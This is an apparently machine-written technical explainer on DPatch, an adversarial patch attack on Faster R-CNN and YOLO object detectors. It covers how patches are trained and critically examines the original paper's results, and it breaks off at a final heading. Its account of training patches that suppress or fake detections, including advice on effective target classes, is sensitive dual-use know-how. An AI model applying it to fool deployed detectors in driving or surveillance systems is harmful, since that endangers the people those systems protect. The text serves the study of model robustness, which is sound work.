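# DPatch and adversarial patches against the region proposal stage of two-stage object detectors

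## How does a two-stage detector find objects, and where can a patch interfere?

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a class name such as "dog" or "bus" and a confidence score. An image classifier returns only one set of class scores for the whole image. Most detectors follow one of two designs. A two-stage detector first proposes regions likely to hold an object, then classifies each region and refines its box. A one-stage detector predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. The standard two-stage detector is Faster R-CNN, which Ren, He and colleagues presented in *Faster R-CNN* (2015). *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still describes it as a leading choice for high-accuracy detection in autonomous driving, medical imaging and video surveillance.

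An adversarial patch is a small picture that an attacker computes to make a neural network give wrong results on images that contain it. DPatch is an adversarial patch for object detectors. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a square patch, 40 by 40 pixels by default, with the aim of making it the only region that Faster R-CNN treats as an object. How well a square of that size works depends on how the detector forms its candidate boxes and discards nearly all of them.

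### From pixels to proposals

Ren and colleagues rescale every image so that its shorter side is 600 pixels. A street photograph might become 1000 by 600 pixels. It first passes through the backbone, a stack of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position. Ren and colleagues used the 13 convolutional layers of a network called VGG-16, or the 5 of a smaller one called ZF. The backbone turns the photograph into a feature map, a grid of about 60 by 40 positions, one for every 16 pixels in each direction, with a list of numbers at each position (512 of them for VGG-16). The detector is designed so that both stages share this map, which reduces the extra time needed to find proposals to about 10 milliseconds per image, compared with roughly 1.5 seconds for Selective Search, the older external method.

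The first stage, the region proposal network (RPN), slides a 3 × 3 window over the feature map. At each position it evaluates nine anchors, which are preset box shapes centred on that position. The anchors combine three sizes (areas of 128², 256² and 512² pixels) with three aspect ratios (1:1, 1:2 and 2:1). A feature map with 60 × 40 positions therefore has 21,600 anchors, which the paper rounds to 20,000.

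For each anchor the RPN outputs an objectness score, its estimate that the box holds an object of any class, and four offsets that move and stretch the anchor to fit that object. If the anchor has centre $(x_a, y_a)$, width $w_a$ and height $h_a$, and the adjusted box has centre $(x, y)$, width $w$ and height $h$, the offsets are

$$t_x = \frac{x - x_a}{w_a}, \quad t_y = \frac{y - y_a}{h_a}, \quad t_w = \log\frac{w}{w_a}, \quad t_h = \log\frac{h}{h_a}.$$

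For an anchor 128 pixels wide, $t_x = 0.25$ moves the centre 32 pixels to the right, and $t_w = 0.41$ makes the box about one and a half times as wide. The region proposal network applies the same weights at every position, so a pattern that gets a high objectness score in one corner of the image should get about the same score elsewhere.

Many of the 20,000 adjusted boxes lie almost on top of one another. To remove near-duplicates, the detector measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they jointly cover. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels to the right of the other, share 8,000 pixels and jointly cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 10 pixels, the IoU is 9,000/11,000, or 0.82.

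Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box with the highest objectness, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds 0.7, and repeats with the next remaining box. Of the pairs above, it keeps both boxes that are 20 pixels apart but deletes the lower-scoring of the two that are 10 pixels apart. About 2,000 boxes remain. The detector sorts them by objectness and, in the usual test setting, passes the top 300 to the second stage as proposals, also called regions of interest (RoIs).

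### From proposals to labelled boxes

The second stage is an earlier detector, from Girshick's *Fast R-CNN* (2015), which relied on an outside program for its proposals. Proposals differ in size, but the layers that classify them need an input of fixed size. RoI pooling therefore divides the part of the feature map that each proposal covers into a grid of, say, 7 by 7 cells and keeps the largest value of each feature in each cell. If a proposal spans 28 by 14 positions, each cell covers 4 by 2 positions.

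Fully connected layers then use the pooled features to predict a probability for each of the K object classes plus a "background" class. They also predict a new set of four offsets for each class, so that a box can take one shape as a "person" and another as a "bicycle". Finally, the detector runs NMS again within each class, so a confident "person" box can delete other "person" boxes but not a "dog" box.

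### What the training rewards

Both stages learn from images in which people have drawn the true boxes. For the RPN, Ren and colleagues label an anchor positive if its IoU with any true box exceeds 0.7, or if it has the highest IoU of any anchor with some true box. They label a remaining anchor negative if its IoU is below 0.3 with every true box, and ignore the rest. They also ignore anchors that cross the edge of the image, which leaves about 6,000 of the 20,000. Negatives far outnumber positives, so each training step uses a random sample of 256 anchors from one image, at most half of them positive, with negatives filling any shortfall. An object only 40 pixels square, measured on the rescaled image, has an IoU of just under 0.1 with even the smallest anchors, so it can gain a positive anchor only through the highest-IoU rule.

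The RPN's loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$L_{\text{RPN}} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{cls}}} \sum_i L_{\text{cls}}(p_i, p_i^*) + \lambda \frac{1}{N_{\text{reg}}} \sum_i p_i^* \, L_{\text{reg}}(t_i, t_i^*).$$

Here $p_i$ is the objectness that the network predicts for anchor $i$, and $p_i^*$ is 1 for a positive anchor and 0 for a negative one. $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the log loss, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the right answer. The second sum compares the predicted offsets $t_i$ with the correct ones $t_i^*$, and the factor $p_i^*$ makes its terms zero for negatives, which have no correct box. With $N_{\text{cls}} = 256$, $N_{\text{reg}}$ about 2,400 and $\lambda = 10$, the two sums are weighted nearly equally.

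For a proposal with true class $u$ (0 for background), Girshick's second-stage loss has the same build:

$$L_{\text{second}} = -\log p_u + \lambda \, 1_{u \geq 1} \sum_{j \in \{x, y, w, h\}} \text{smooth}_{L_1}(t_j^u - v_j).$$

The first term penalizes a low probability for the true class. The second compares the predicted offsets for that class with the correct ones, $v$, and applies only to proposals labeled as objects. For an error $d$, smooth L1 equals $0.5d^2$ when $|d| < 1$ and $|d| - 0.5$ otherwise, so one box with a very large error does not dominate the loss. Girshick takes 64 proposals from each training image. A quarter of them have an IoU of at least 0.5 with a true box and are labeled with its class. The rest, whose highest IoU with any true box is between 0.1 and 0.5, are labeled as background.

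*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) writes the total loss of Faster R-CNN as the sum of four terms, a classification term and a box term from each stage. Training calculates how this sum changes with each network weight and adjusts the weights accordingly. An attacker can do the same calculation for each pixel and adjust the pixels while keeping the weights fixed.

That calculation is incomplete because the coordinates of the proposals also depend on the pixels. The joint training procedure in *Faster R-CNN*, which Ren and colleagues included in their released Python code, treats these coordinates as constants when it backpropagates through the second stage. NMS either keeps a box or deletes it, which gives no usable gradient. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem in *ShapeShifter*, an attack on Faster R-CNN with printed stop signs. In each iteration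 they ran the RPN forward, froze the surviving proposals and attacked their class scores, an approximation they found good enough for their purpose. With this method, the second-stage loss provides a gradient for spoiling the labels of existing proposals, but only the RPN's own two loss terms provide one for creating or removing proposals.

### YOLO has no proposal stage

*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, the best-known family of one-stage detectors. The network divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell predicts two boxes, a confidence for each box, and one set of class probabilities that both boxes share. For 20 classes, the network outputs 7 × 7 × 30 numbers, which describe 98 boxes per image, compared with about 20,000 anchors in Faster R-CNN. The confidence represents the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by the box's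 likely IoU with that object. Multiplying the confidence by a class probability gives the box's final score for that class. A single squared-error loss covers positions, confidences and classes.

The last layers of the first YOLO connect every output to every part of the image, so a patch anywhere can in principle influence all 98 boxes. Later versions such as YOLOv2 attach default boxes to each position of a feature map, much as an RPN does, but still predict objectness and class in the same pass. None of these versions passes proposals from one stage to another, so an experiment on YOLO can show how a patch affects a detector's final boxes but not how it affects a proposal stage.

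### How a benchmark scores a detector

Nearly all DPatch results are reported in mean average precision (mAP), and the original ones come from Pascal VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2007) defines a detection as correct if its IoU with a true box of the same class exceeds 0.5. Repeated detections count as errors, so five detections of one object count as one correct detection and four false ones.

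The scoring program takes one class at a time and sorts all detections of that class, over all test images, by confidence. Going down the list, it keeps track of precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of all true objects found so far). Suppose the test images hold four dogs and the detector reports four "dog" boxes:

| Rank | Detection | Precision so far | Recall so far |
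|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | correct | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | false | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | correct | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Pascal VOC 2007 condenses such a list into an average precision (AP) by looking at eleven recall levels, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{11} \sum_{r \in \{0,\, 0.1,\, \ldots,\, 1\}} p_{\text{interp}}(r),$$

where $p_{\text{interp}}(r)$ is the highest precision anywhere in the list at a recall of $r$ or more, and 0 if the list never gets that far. In the example the six levels from 0 to 0.5 each contribute 1, the levels 0.6 and 0.7 contribute 0.75 each, and the last three contribute nothing. The AP is 7.5/11, or 68.2%. The mAP is the mean of the APs of all classes.

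If the detector in the example misses the third dog, the last row disappears and the AP drops to 6/11, or 54.5%. If it still finds all three dogs but also reports a false "dog" with higher confidence than any of them, the precisions become 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5, and the AP drops to 47.3%. The false detection lowers AP more than the missed dog does, but both lower it, so a fall in mAP alone doesn't show whether the detector missed objects or reported false ones.

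Under the eleven-point rule, a detector also scores an AP of at least 1/11, or 9.09%, if its top-ranked detection is correct, and exactly 1/11 if its recall also stays below 10%. If a class has 100 objects and the detector finds only one and ranks it first, precision at recall 0 is 1, and the ten other levels contribute 0 because recall never reaches 0.1. Finding nine objects would give the same score. A best precision of one half at recall levels 0 and 0.1, and 0 at the higher levels, also gives 1/11. This value recurs for several classes in the DPatch results of Liu and colleagues. From 2010 the Pascal VOC organisers computed AP from all points of the curve, which removes this effect.

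### What makes a picture an adversarial patch

The idea comes from attacks on classifiers. Earlier attacks mostly changed every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on invisibility and replaced all the pixels in one region. They looked for a patch $p$ that maximises

$$E_{x,\,t,\,l}\, \log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t)),$$

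where $A$ pastes the patch into image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$ such as a rotation or a change of size, and $\hat{y}$ is the class that the attacker wants. In practice one draws an image, a place and a transformation at random, pastes the patch, computes how each patch pixel affects the probability of $\hat{y}$, adjusts the pixels a little, and starts again. The average over many images makes the patch work in scenes it has never met. The average over transformations is a technique with a name of its own, expectation over transformation, and makes the patch survive turning, resizing and, in printed versions, changes of light. In one demonstration the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table as "banana" with 97% confidence; with a printed "toaster" sticker on the table, it answered "toaster" with 99%. For detectors, Brown and colleagues expected less: a toaster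 patch would pass for a toaster and leave the rest of the image alone.

That training needs gradients, so the attacker needs access to the model. Chen and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the model's structure and weights well enough to compute its outputs and gradients, and black-box if the attacker has no such access. Many black-box tests work by transfer. Brown and colleagues, for instance, trained one patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth.

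A gradient step can push a pixel value outside the 0–255 range that an ordinary image file stores, for example from 250 to 270. *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018), which attacks the RPN, corrects this by clipping every value back into the range after each step. Chen and colleagues instead pass the pixels through the hyperbolic tangent, a function whose bounded output keeps them within the valid range. Without either method, an attacker may measure the effect of an image that no file or printer could reproduce.

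A patch can affect a unit in the network only if it overlaps the unit's receptive field, which is the part of the input image that can influence that unit. A unit depends on 3 by 3 pixels after one 3-by-3 convolution and 5 by 5 after two, and pooling layers widen the field faster. For the RPN, Ren and colleagues give a receptive field 171 pixels across with the ZF backbone and 228 with VGG-16. With VGG-16, a 40-pixel-wide patch at the left edge of a 1000-pixel-wide image therefore cannot change any RPN output centred more than about 155 pixels from that edge.

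### Five points where a patch can act

The patch changes pixels only inside its own square, and all its other effects pass through the feature map. Both stages use that map, so a single disturbance can change both the objectness scores and the class scores, but only those whose receptive fields include part of the patch.

A patch can raise the objectness score of boxes that hold nothing, or lower the score of boxes that hold an object. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) train patches of the second kind against YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN. They point out that this is hard because hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes may overlap one object, and if the patch suppresses one, NMS keeps another. The patch's position probably matters too. The largest anchors are 512 pixels across but the receptive field is 228, so their scores depend only on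 the middle of the object.

An attack can target the box offsets, because a proposal with good objectness is of little use if its box is in the wrong place. Li and colleagues add a "shape loss" that drives the offsets of correct proposals towards very large values, and *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) uses a similar term to shift and deform candidate boxes. Ren and colleagues tested the effect of removing the offsets, using a second stage with the ZF backbone that had been trained on Selective Search proposals. With 300 RPN proposals per image, it reached 56.8% mAP on Pascal VOC 2007. With the RPN's offsets switched off, so that the raw anchors served as proposals, it still reached 52.1%. Removing the offsets does only modest harm, so an attacker has to make them badly wrong.

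The detector ranks its proposals by objectness score and sends only about 300 to the second stage, so a patch could try to push real objects off this list. In the same experiment, Ren and colleagues switched off the objectness scores and picked boxes at random: mAP was 55.8% with 1,000 boxes, 51.4% with 300 and 44.6% with 100. Since random selection preserves most of the accuracy, a patch has to make the ranking worse than random. NMS gives the patch little help, because a 40-by-40 box inside a 300-by-200 object has an IoU of 0.03 with the object's box, far below the 0.7 NMS threshold for deleting a box. To push that object off the list, the patch would have to raise about 300 separate boxes above it.

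*Class scores.* The detector can still assign a good proposal the wrong class, or label it background and drop the object at this last step. Chen and colleagues attack this step. A patch can also add a detection here without disturbing the others. Because NMS runs within each class, a patch that produces a confident "person" box in every photograph leaves the "dog" boxes in place but lowers the AP for "person".

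## How is a DPatch trained?

Liu and colleagues designed DPatch after finding that the "toaster" patch of Brown and colleagues failed on a detector. When they pasted that patch into a photograph, Faster R-CNN still recognised every object. They attributed this to the number of targets, since a classifier gives one answer per image, whereas Faster R-CNN examines about 20,000 regions. The comparison was a little unfair because Brown and colleagues had trained their patch only on classifiers, and "toaster" is not among the 20 Pascal VOC classes, so a detector trained on that benchmark could not have reported one. Still, the result led Liu and colleagues to their central idea of training a patch against box positions and class labels at the same time.

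### The two objectives

The method uses a function $A(x, s, P)$ that places patch $P$ on image $x$ at shift $s$, the position of the patch's top left corner. The patch covers whatever was there. For a patch 40 pixels square, the pixel in column $i$ and row $j$ of the result is

$$A(x,s,P)_{i,j} = \begin{cases} P_{i-s_x,\; j-s_y} & \text{if } 0 \le i-s_x < 40 \text{ and } 0 \le j-s_y < 40, \\ x_{i,j} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

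An untargeted patch is meant only to spoil detection, with no particular class to be reported. Liu and colleagues define it in their equation (2) as the patch that makes the detector's loss on the correct answers as large as possible:

$$\hat{P}_u = \arg\max_P \; E_{x,s}\left[L(A(x,s,P);\, \hat{y}, \hat{B})\right].$$

Here $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{B}$ are the true classes and true boxes, $L$ is the loss of the detector, and $E_{x,s}$ is an average over images and shifts. (In the formula of Brown and colleagues, $\hat{y}$ was the class that the attacker wanted.) A targeted patch is meant to make the detector report one chosen class. Equation (3) defines it as the patch that makes the loss on a false answer as small as possible:

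$$\hat{P}_t = \arg\min_P \; E_{x,s}\left[L(A(x,s,P);\, y_t, B_t)\right],$$

where $y_t$ is the chosen class and $B_t$ the chosen box.

Neither equation lists the terms of $L$. If $L$ is the ordinary four-term training loss of Faster R-CNN, training also uses the RPN's gradient, which pushes the patch to create and remove proposals.

The average covers images and shifts but not rotations, sizes or lighting. This training therefore prepares the patch only for digital images into which someone pastes it upright and at its original size, although Liu and colleagues call it very practical for real-world attacks. The text around the equations describes a shift $s$ drawn uniformly over the whole scene, but the default patch sits in the top left corner of every image, so $s$ is constant and the average runs over images only. A separate "randomly-located" version draws a new shift at each iteration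 and keeps the patch's pixels the same.

### The replacement ground truth

Liu and colleagues replace the ground truth, the list of an image's true boxes and classes, with a single entry:

$$[\text{patch}_x,\; \text{patch}_y,\; \text{patch}_w,\; \text{patch}_h,\; \text{target label}].$$

For a default patch labeled as a person, the entry is [0, 0, 40, 40, 15]. The first two numbers are the coordinates of the image's corner, the next two are the patch's width and height, and 15 is the index of "person" in the class list. A photograph of two dogs and a sofa is now annotated as containing only one very small person in the corner.

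The loss has no separate term for the dogs or the sofa, and doesn't need one. A detector's loss penalises any box it reports where the annotation has no object, so removing the dogs from the annotation makes detecting them a mistake. On Faster R-CNN, the patch should therefore become the only valid region of interest. On YOLO, the equivalent aim is for only the grid cells containing the patch to have high confidence.

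### The training loop

Training starts from a detector that already works and a patch of random pixels. Each iteration then goes through these steps:

1. Take an image and set its real annotation aside.
2. Paste the current patch into it, in the corner or at a random shift.
3. Write the replacement ground truth for that position.
4. Run the detector and compute its loss against the replacement.
5. Trace the loss back through the network to the pixels under the patch, and change those pixels.

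With a step size $\eta$, the simplest form of the last step for a targeted patch is

$$P \leftarrow P - \eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial P}.$$

Training changes only the patch, which has 4,800 numbers at 40 by 40 pixels in three colours. Liu and colleagues also trained patches of 20 by 20 and 80 by 80 pixels. They picked four target classes at random (bike, boat, cow and tv) and ran about 200,000 iterations. If each iteration uses one image, as in Ren and colleagues' training of the RPN, this is about 40 passes through the 5,011 training and validation images of Pascal VOC 2007. For the "tv" patch, the attack stopped improving after about 180,000 iterations.

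The description of the method gives no step size or rule for choosing one. It also has no clipping step, so a pixel value could drift to 400 or −150 during training. The installation guide for Liu and colleagues' released code does not mention clipping either. The only pretrained detector it names is a YOLO model, with code adapted from a PyTorch version of YOLOv2, so it does not document the settings of the Faster R-CNN experiments.

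### Untargeted patches and label 0

For the untargeted patch, the described training procedure differs from equation (2), which maximizes the loss on the true boxes and classes. The procedure instead uses the replacement ground truth for both kinds of patch and sets the target label to 0 for the untargeted kind. Liu and colleagues also write that the detector need not locate an untargeted patch accurately or assign it a class. That is consistent with equation (2), but not with a replacement ground truth that consists of the patch's box and a label.

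The difference affects what the patch learns. The log loss has no upper limit, so training under equation (2) can always increase it by making a wrong prediction more confident, and false detections increase it as much as missed objects do. With the replacement ground truth, training minimises the loss towards zero, and false detections away from the patch increase that loss. Both procedures can lower mAP, but the first should tend to add spurious boxes across the image, while the second should tend to suppress detections away from the patch.

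The meaning of label 0 depends on how the detector numbers its classes. In the alphabetical Pascal VOC list, "person" is fifteenth. Liu and colleagues give it the index 15, so they count from 1, which leaves 0 for "background", as is usual in Faster R-CNN. In that case, the losses of the two stages assign conflicting labels to the patch's region. The RPN's loss does not use class names, so it labels the patch's box as an object and trains the patch to attract a proposal. The second stage's loss labels the same region as background. A patch that satisfied both would produce a proposal that the detector discards, leaving the final list of detections empty.

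YOLO has no background class. If a YOLO program numbers its classes from 0, label 0 means "aeroplane", and the "untargeted" patch would in fact be targeted at aeroplanes. Label 15 would mean "pottedplant", so the example for "person" cannot apply unchanged. Liu and colleagues do not say which numbering their YOLO experiments used. According to the guide to their released code, there is a single training command with no option for the kind of attack, and each patch is stored in a folder named after its target class. This is consistent with untargeted and targeted training differing only in the label, but does not prove it.

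None of these readings gives equation (2). The untargeted results of Liu and colleagues are therefore best understood as results for a patch trained with label 0, not as evidence about how well maximising the loss on true labels works.

### How many anchors match the patch?

The replacement ground truth affects the RPN through its anchor labels. The arithmetic from here on does not appear in *DPATCH*. It applies the published settings of Ren and colleagues to the patch, because *DPATCH* mentions three anchor sizes and three shapes but does not give their dimensions or the scale of its images.

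Like any object of its size, a 40-pixel patch has an IoU of 1,600/16,384, or 0.098, with a smallest anchor that contains it. The image's scale changes this number. Many Pascal VOC photographs measure 500 by 375 pixels, and Faster R-CNN enlarges them 1.6 times, to 800 by 600. Liu and colleagues write that they add the patch before the image enters the detector. If that means before the enlargement, a 40-pixel patch reaches the network 64 pixels wide. The highest IoU that each patch size can reach with any of the smallest anchors is then as follows:

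| Patch side | Pasted after enlargement | Pasted before enlargement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 40 pixels | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 80 pixels | 0.39 | 1.00 |

In either case, the default 40-pixel patch's IoU with every anchor is below 0.3, the limit for background anchors, so the patch gets a positive anchor only through the highest-IoU rule. Ren and colleagues added this rule for rare cases in which no anchor has an IoU above 0.7, but for a DPatch of this size it applies in every training step.

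When the patch is in the middle of an image, about 25 to 90 of the smallest anchors contain all of it and tie for best match, and the rule makes them all positive. The number depends on how a program rounds the anchors' sides. A patch in the corner, the default position, has far fewer positive anchors because training ignores anchors that cross the edge of the image. If the anchors' centres lie 8, 24, 40 and so on pixels from each edge, the first 128-pixel square that fits inside the image starts 8 pixels from the top and 8 from the left. It covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 40-pixel patch, for an IoU of 0.06. Every other anchor has a lower IoU, so the patch has exactly one positive anchor.

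That anchor also fits badly. Shrinking it from 128 pixels to 40 requires offsets of $t_w = t_h = \log(40/128) = -1.16$, or −0.69 for a patch enlarged to 64 pixels. An anchor that passes the 0.7 rule never needs a width or height offset beyond ±0.36, so the pretrained network has had little training on offsets this large. This may partly explain why, when Liu and colleagues trained their "bike" patch, the box loss was still comparatively high after 200,000 iterations, although the class loss had fallen to about 0 within 100,000. The detector classified the patch as a bike without locating it accurately. They saw no need to train further, since the detector was already failing on the real objects.

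### How strongly does training suppress a real object?

For example, an enlarged photograph might measure 800 by 600 pixels, with a dog 300 pixels wide and 200 high in the middle and a default patch in the corner. About 6,000 anchors lie wholly inside the image. One is positive because of the patch, and the rest are negative, including those that fit the dog. The random sample of 256 anchors at each step contains the one positive and 255 negatives, so any given negative anchor has about a 4% chance of being included.

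| Anchors' IoU with the dog | Number in the image | Average number sampled as background per step |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.7 | 12 | 0.5 |
| at least 0.5 | 116 | 5 |
| at least 0.3 | 520 | 22 |

Each row includes the anchors of the rows above it, and the counts are averages over small shifts of the dog. In ordinary training, the 12 anchors in the first row would be positive and enter the loss at every step. With the replacement ground truth, one of them enters the loss as background about every second step. More than 200 of the 256 sampled anchors have little or no overlap with the dog, and the network already scores most of these as background.

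These numbers understate the pressure to suppress real objects, because larger errors count for more. With the log loss, the gradient with respect to an anchor's score is proportional to the gap between its predicted objectness and its label. An anchor on the dog with an objectness of 0.95 and the label 0 therefore produces a gradient 95 times as large as an anchor on the lawn with an objectness of 0.01 and the same label. The sampling also evens out over time. In 200,000 such steps, training would draw one of the dog's 12 best anchors about 100,000 times. Training therefore does push the patch to suppress real objects, although only through a small and irregular share of each step.

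With the VGG-16 backbone, a 64-pixel-wide patch in the top-left corner cannot change any RPN output centred more than about 178 pixels from the left or top edge. The dog's 12 best anchors are all centred beyond that distance, so their loss has zero gradient with respect to every pixel of the patch, however often training samples them. A randomly shifted patch sometimes lands close enough to the dog to get a usable gradient. A deeper backbone such as ResNet-101 has a wider receptive field, so the patch can affect outputs farther away.

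The second stage may not train a DPatch to lower the class scores of real objects. Under Girshick's rule, training uses a proposal as a background example only if its highest IoU with a true box is between 0.1 and 0.5. The patch is now the only box labeled as true, and a proposal around the dog has an IoU of 0 with it, so the rule leaves that proposal out of the loss. A program that lowers the limit from 0.1 to 0 would include the proposal as background, and so train the patch to lower the dog's class score. Liu and colleagues do not report which limit they used.

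The patch itself can also be missing from the second stage's loss, because it counts as an example of its target class only if some proposal has an IoU of at least 0.5 with its box. To reach that threshold, a square proposal around a 40-pixel patch can be at most 56 pixels wide, so the RPN first has to shrink a 128-pixel anchor by more than half. Many implementations avoid the problem by adding the ground-truth boxes to the proposals during training, so the class loss can start to fall immediately.

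YOLO does no such sampling. Liu and colleagues ran it with a 10 by 10 grid of cells instead of the 7 by 7 grid they give as its default. With two boxes per cell, as in the first YOLO, this grid produces 200 boxes. One of them is responsible for the patch, and the loss pushes the confidence of the other 199 towards zero in every iteration. Redmon and colleagues halve the weight of this part of the loss, but it always includes the boxes on the dog, and in the first YOLO a patch in the corner can affect those boxes. The same replacement ground truth therefore pushes confidence down more consistently in YOLO than in Faster R-CNN, and a DPatch that empties the output of one detector may not empty the output of the other.

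### White-box training and black-box use

DPatch's training is white-box, because the last step of every iteration needs the detector's gradients. Liu and colleagues nevertheless call DPatch a black-box attack in the abstract of their published workshop paper.

"Black-box" describes only how an attacker can use a finished patch. Liu and colleagues trained a patch on YOLO and tested it on Faster R-CNN by pasting it into new images, and also did the reverse. They also trained a patch on COCO, a larger collection of annotated photographs, and used it against a detector trained on Pascal VOC. In each case, the attacker needs full access to another detector to train the patch, and the patch may not work on the target.

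## What did the DPatch authors measure, and do their figures support their claims?

Liu and colleagues presented DPatch in January 2019 at a workshop on AI safety in Honolulu. Nearly all their evidence is mAP scores on the Pascal VOC 2007 test set. They pasted a finished patch into every test photograph, ran a detector, and compared its mAP with that on the original photographs. Without a patch, YOLO scored 65.7%, while Faster R-CNN scored 70.01% with the VGG-16 backbone and 75.10% with the deeper ResNet-101 backbone. They don't identify any of the scores with a patch as VGG-16 results, so every Faster R-CNN figure below is for either ResNet-101 or an unnamed backbone.

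### The main scores

These are the mAP scores, in percent, as Liu and colleagues print them:

| Patch | Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| none | 75.10 | 65.70 |
| untargeted | 2.90 | 0.00 |
| targeted | 0.98 | 1.85 |
| trained on the other detector | 1.72 | 0.02 |
| untargeted, trained on COCO | 28.00 | 24.34 |

The targeted patch for Faster R-CNN targets the class "tv" and measures 20 by 20 pixels, about 0.2% of the area of a 500 by 375 pixel photograph. In four example photographs, the detector labelled the patch "tv" with a probability of 0.997 or 1.000 and reported no other objects. Liu and colleagues do not name the target class for YOLO's 1.85% result.

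During training, mAP fell fastest in the first 40,000 iterations. According to the text, the whole run took about 200,000 iterations, but the axis of the training curve ends at 20,000, probably because a zero is missing.

In the Faster R-CNN experiments, the choice of target class made the largest difference. After 200,000 iterations, a "cow" patch reduced mAP to 0.38% and a "tv" patch to 0.98%, but a "bike" patch reduced it only to about 25% and a "boat" patch to 33.50%. Liu and colleagues therefore advise an attacker to choose tv or cow. They observed that the box loss converges more easily for tv than for bike or person, which fits the weaker result for bike, but they do not explain why the classes differ.

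The differences in score between target classes may be due to chance. DPatch reports one score per class, and every patch starts from random pixels, so two "boat" patches might differ as much as a "boat" patch and a "cow" patch. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, trained patches against YOLOv3 and kept the best of five random starts, because training can get stuck in a poor solution. The advice to prefer tv or cow is based on four patches, without repeated runs.

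### Size and position

To test the effect of patch size, Liu and colleagues trained "cow" patches 20, 40 and 80 pixels wide against Faster R-CNN, which lowered mAP to 0.38%, 0.36% and 0.29%, respectively. They conclude that a larger patch works better, as they had expected. But the largest patch has sixteen times the area of the smallest and lowered mAP by only another 0.09 points. The smallest patch had already brought mAP close to zero, so this experiment could hardly show an effect of size. The "boat" patch, which left mAP at 33.50%, would have been a better choice.

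The DPatch paper also recommends choosing the patch size according to the class under attack, because even the 80-pixel patch did not fully suppress detection of bottles, motorbikes, people and potted plants, which scored between 0.09% and 0.43%. The paper leaves cars and cows off this list, although they scored higher, at 1.00% and 3.92%.

To test position, they compared a 20-pixel "bike" patch in the top left corner with one at random positions, again on Faster R-CNN. The mAP was 25.14% with the fixed patch and 25.51% with the randomly placed one, and the two scores differed by at most one point in every class. They conclude that position does not matter, since Faster R-CNN searches the whole image and so will find the patch anywhere. This would explain why the detector finds the patch, but not why it misses objects far from it.

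The test also used one of the two weak patches, which left the detector with a third of its original score, so it doesn't show whether the "cow" and "tv" patches work equally well from any position. The close agreement is a little odd. A randomly located patch moves at every training iteration, so the two patches should come from separate training runs, and their results would probably differ by more than a point in at least a few of the 20 classes. Perhaps Liu and colleagues trained one patch and only moved it for the test.

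### Transfer to other detectors and datasets

A "person" patch trained on YOLO reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 1.72%, lower than the 2.90% achieved by the untargeted patch trained on Faster R-CNN itself. A patch trained on Faster R-CNN reduced YOLO's mAP to 0.02%, lower than either of the patches trained on YOLO did. An attacker would normally expect a patch to work best against the network it was trained on, because training follows that network's gradients.

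This might be because training without clipping can produce pixel values outside the valid range, which might disturb any network that receives them. The COCO results are some evidence against this explanation. An untargeted patch trained on COCO left Faster R-CNN with 28.00% and YOLO with 24.34%, in both cases 37% of the original score. If extreme pixel values were the only cause, the choice of training photographs should matter much less.

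The COCO results also limit the black-box claim. In the tests between YOLO and Faster R-CNN, the detectors and patches were all trained on Pascal VOC 2007. When the patch came from a different dataset, the detector kept more than a third of its score. An outsider attacking a commercial detector would usually know neither its architecture nor its training images. It is unclear whether the COCO experiment changed both the architecture and the dataset, since Liu and colleagues do not name the detector on which they trained that patch. They also ask whether a patch transfers between versions of Faster R-CNN with different backbones, but report no test.

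### Where the proposals fall

Liu and colleagues wanted to show that the patch works by attracting the detector's regions of interest. They placed a patch in the top left corner of every test image and counted how often a region of interest covered each part of the image.

For YOLO, the DPatch paper shows a grid with a count of regions in each cell. The regions were spread over the whole grid without the patch, but concentrated in cells 1 and 2, where the patch was, once it was added. For Faster R-CNN, the paper shows a map with darker colours for more frequent regions. The regions gathered on the left of the image with the patch and were more evenly spread without it. These maps are the main evidence that proposals cluster on a DPatch.

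The DPatch authors conclude that the patch occupies all the regions of interest, which is a much stronger claim than saying that regions fall on it more often. The Faster R-CNN map has no numbers, and they do not say which patch they used for it. They also do not define what they counted as a region of interest. YOLO has no proposal stage, so its "regions of interest" must be predicted boxes, presumably those above some confidence threshold. For Faster R-CNN, they could have counted either the proposals that the RPN passes on or the detector's final boxes.

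If Liu and colleagues counted proposals, the size of the shift matters a great deal, because proposals on the patch take up some of the 300 places in the second stage. But Ren and colleagues got an mAP of 44.6% in their test with 100 randomly picked boxes, so losing 200 places to the patch would probably not by itself reduce mAP from 75% to 3%. The patch would have to displace nearly all the useful proposals, or the second stage would have to fail as well. One could check this by counting how many real objects still have a proposal with an IoU of at least 0.5, with and without the patch, but they report no such count.

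### Right class, wrong box

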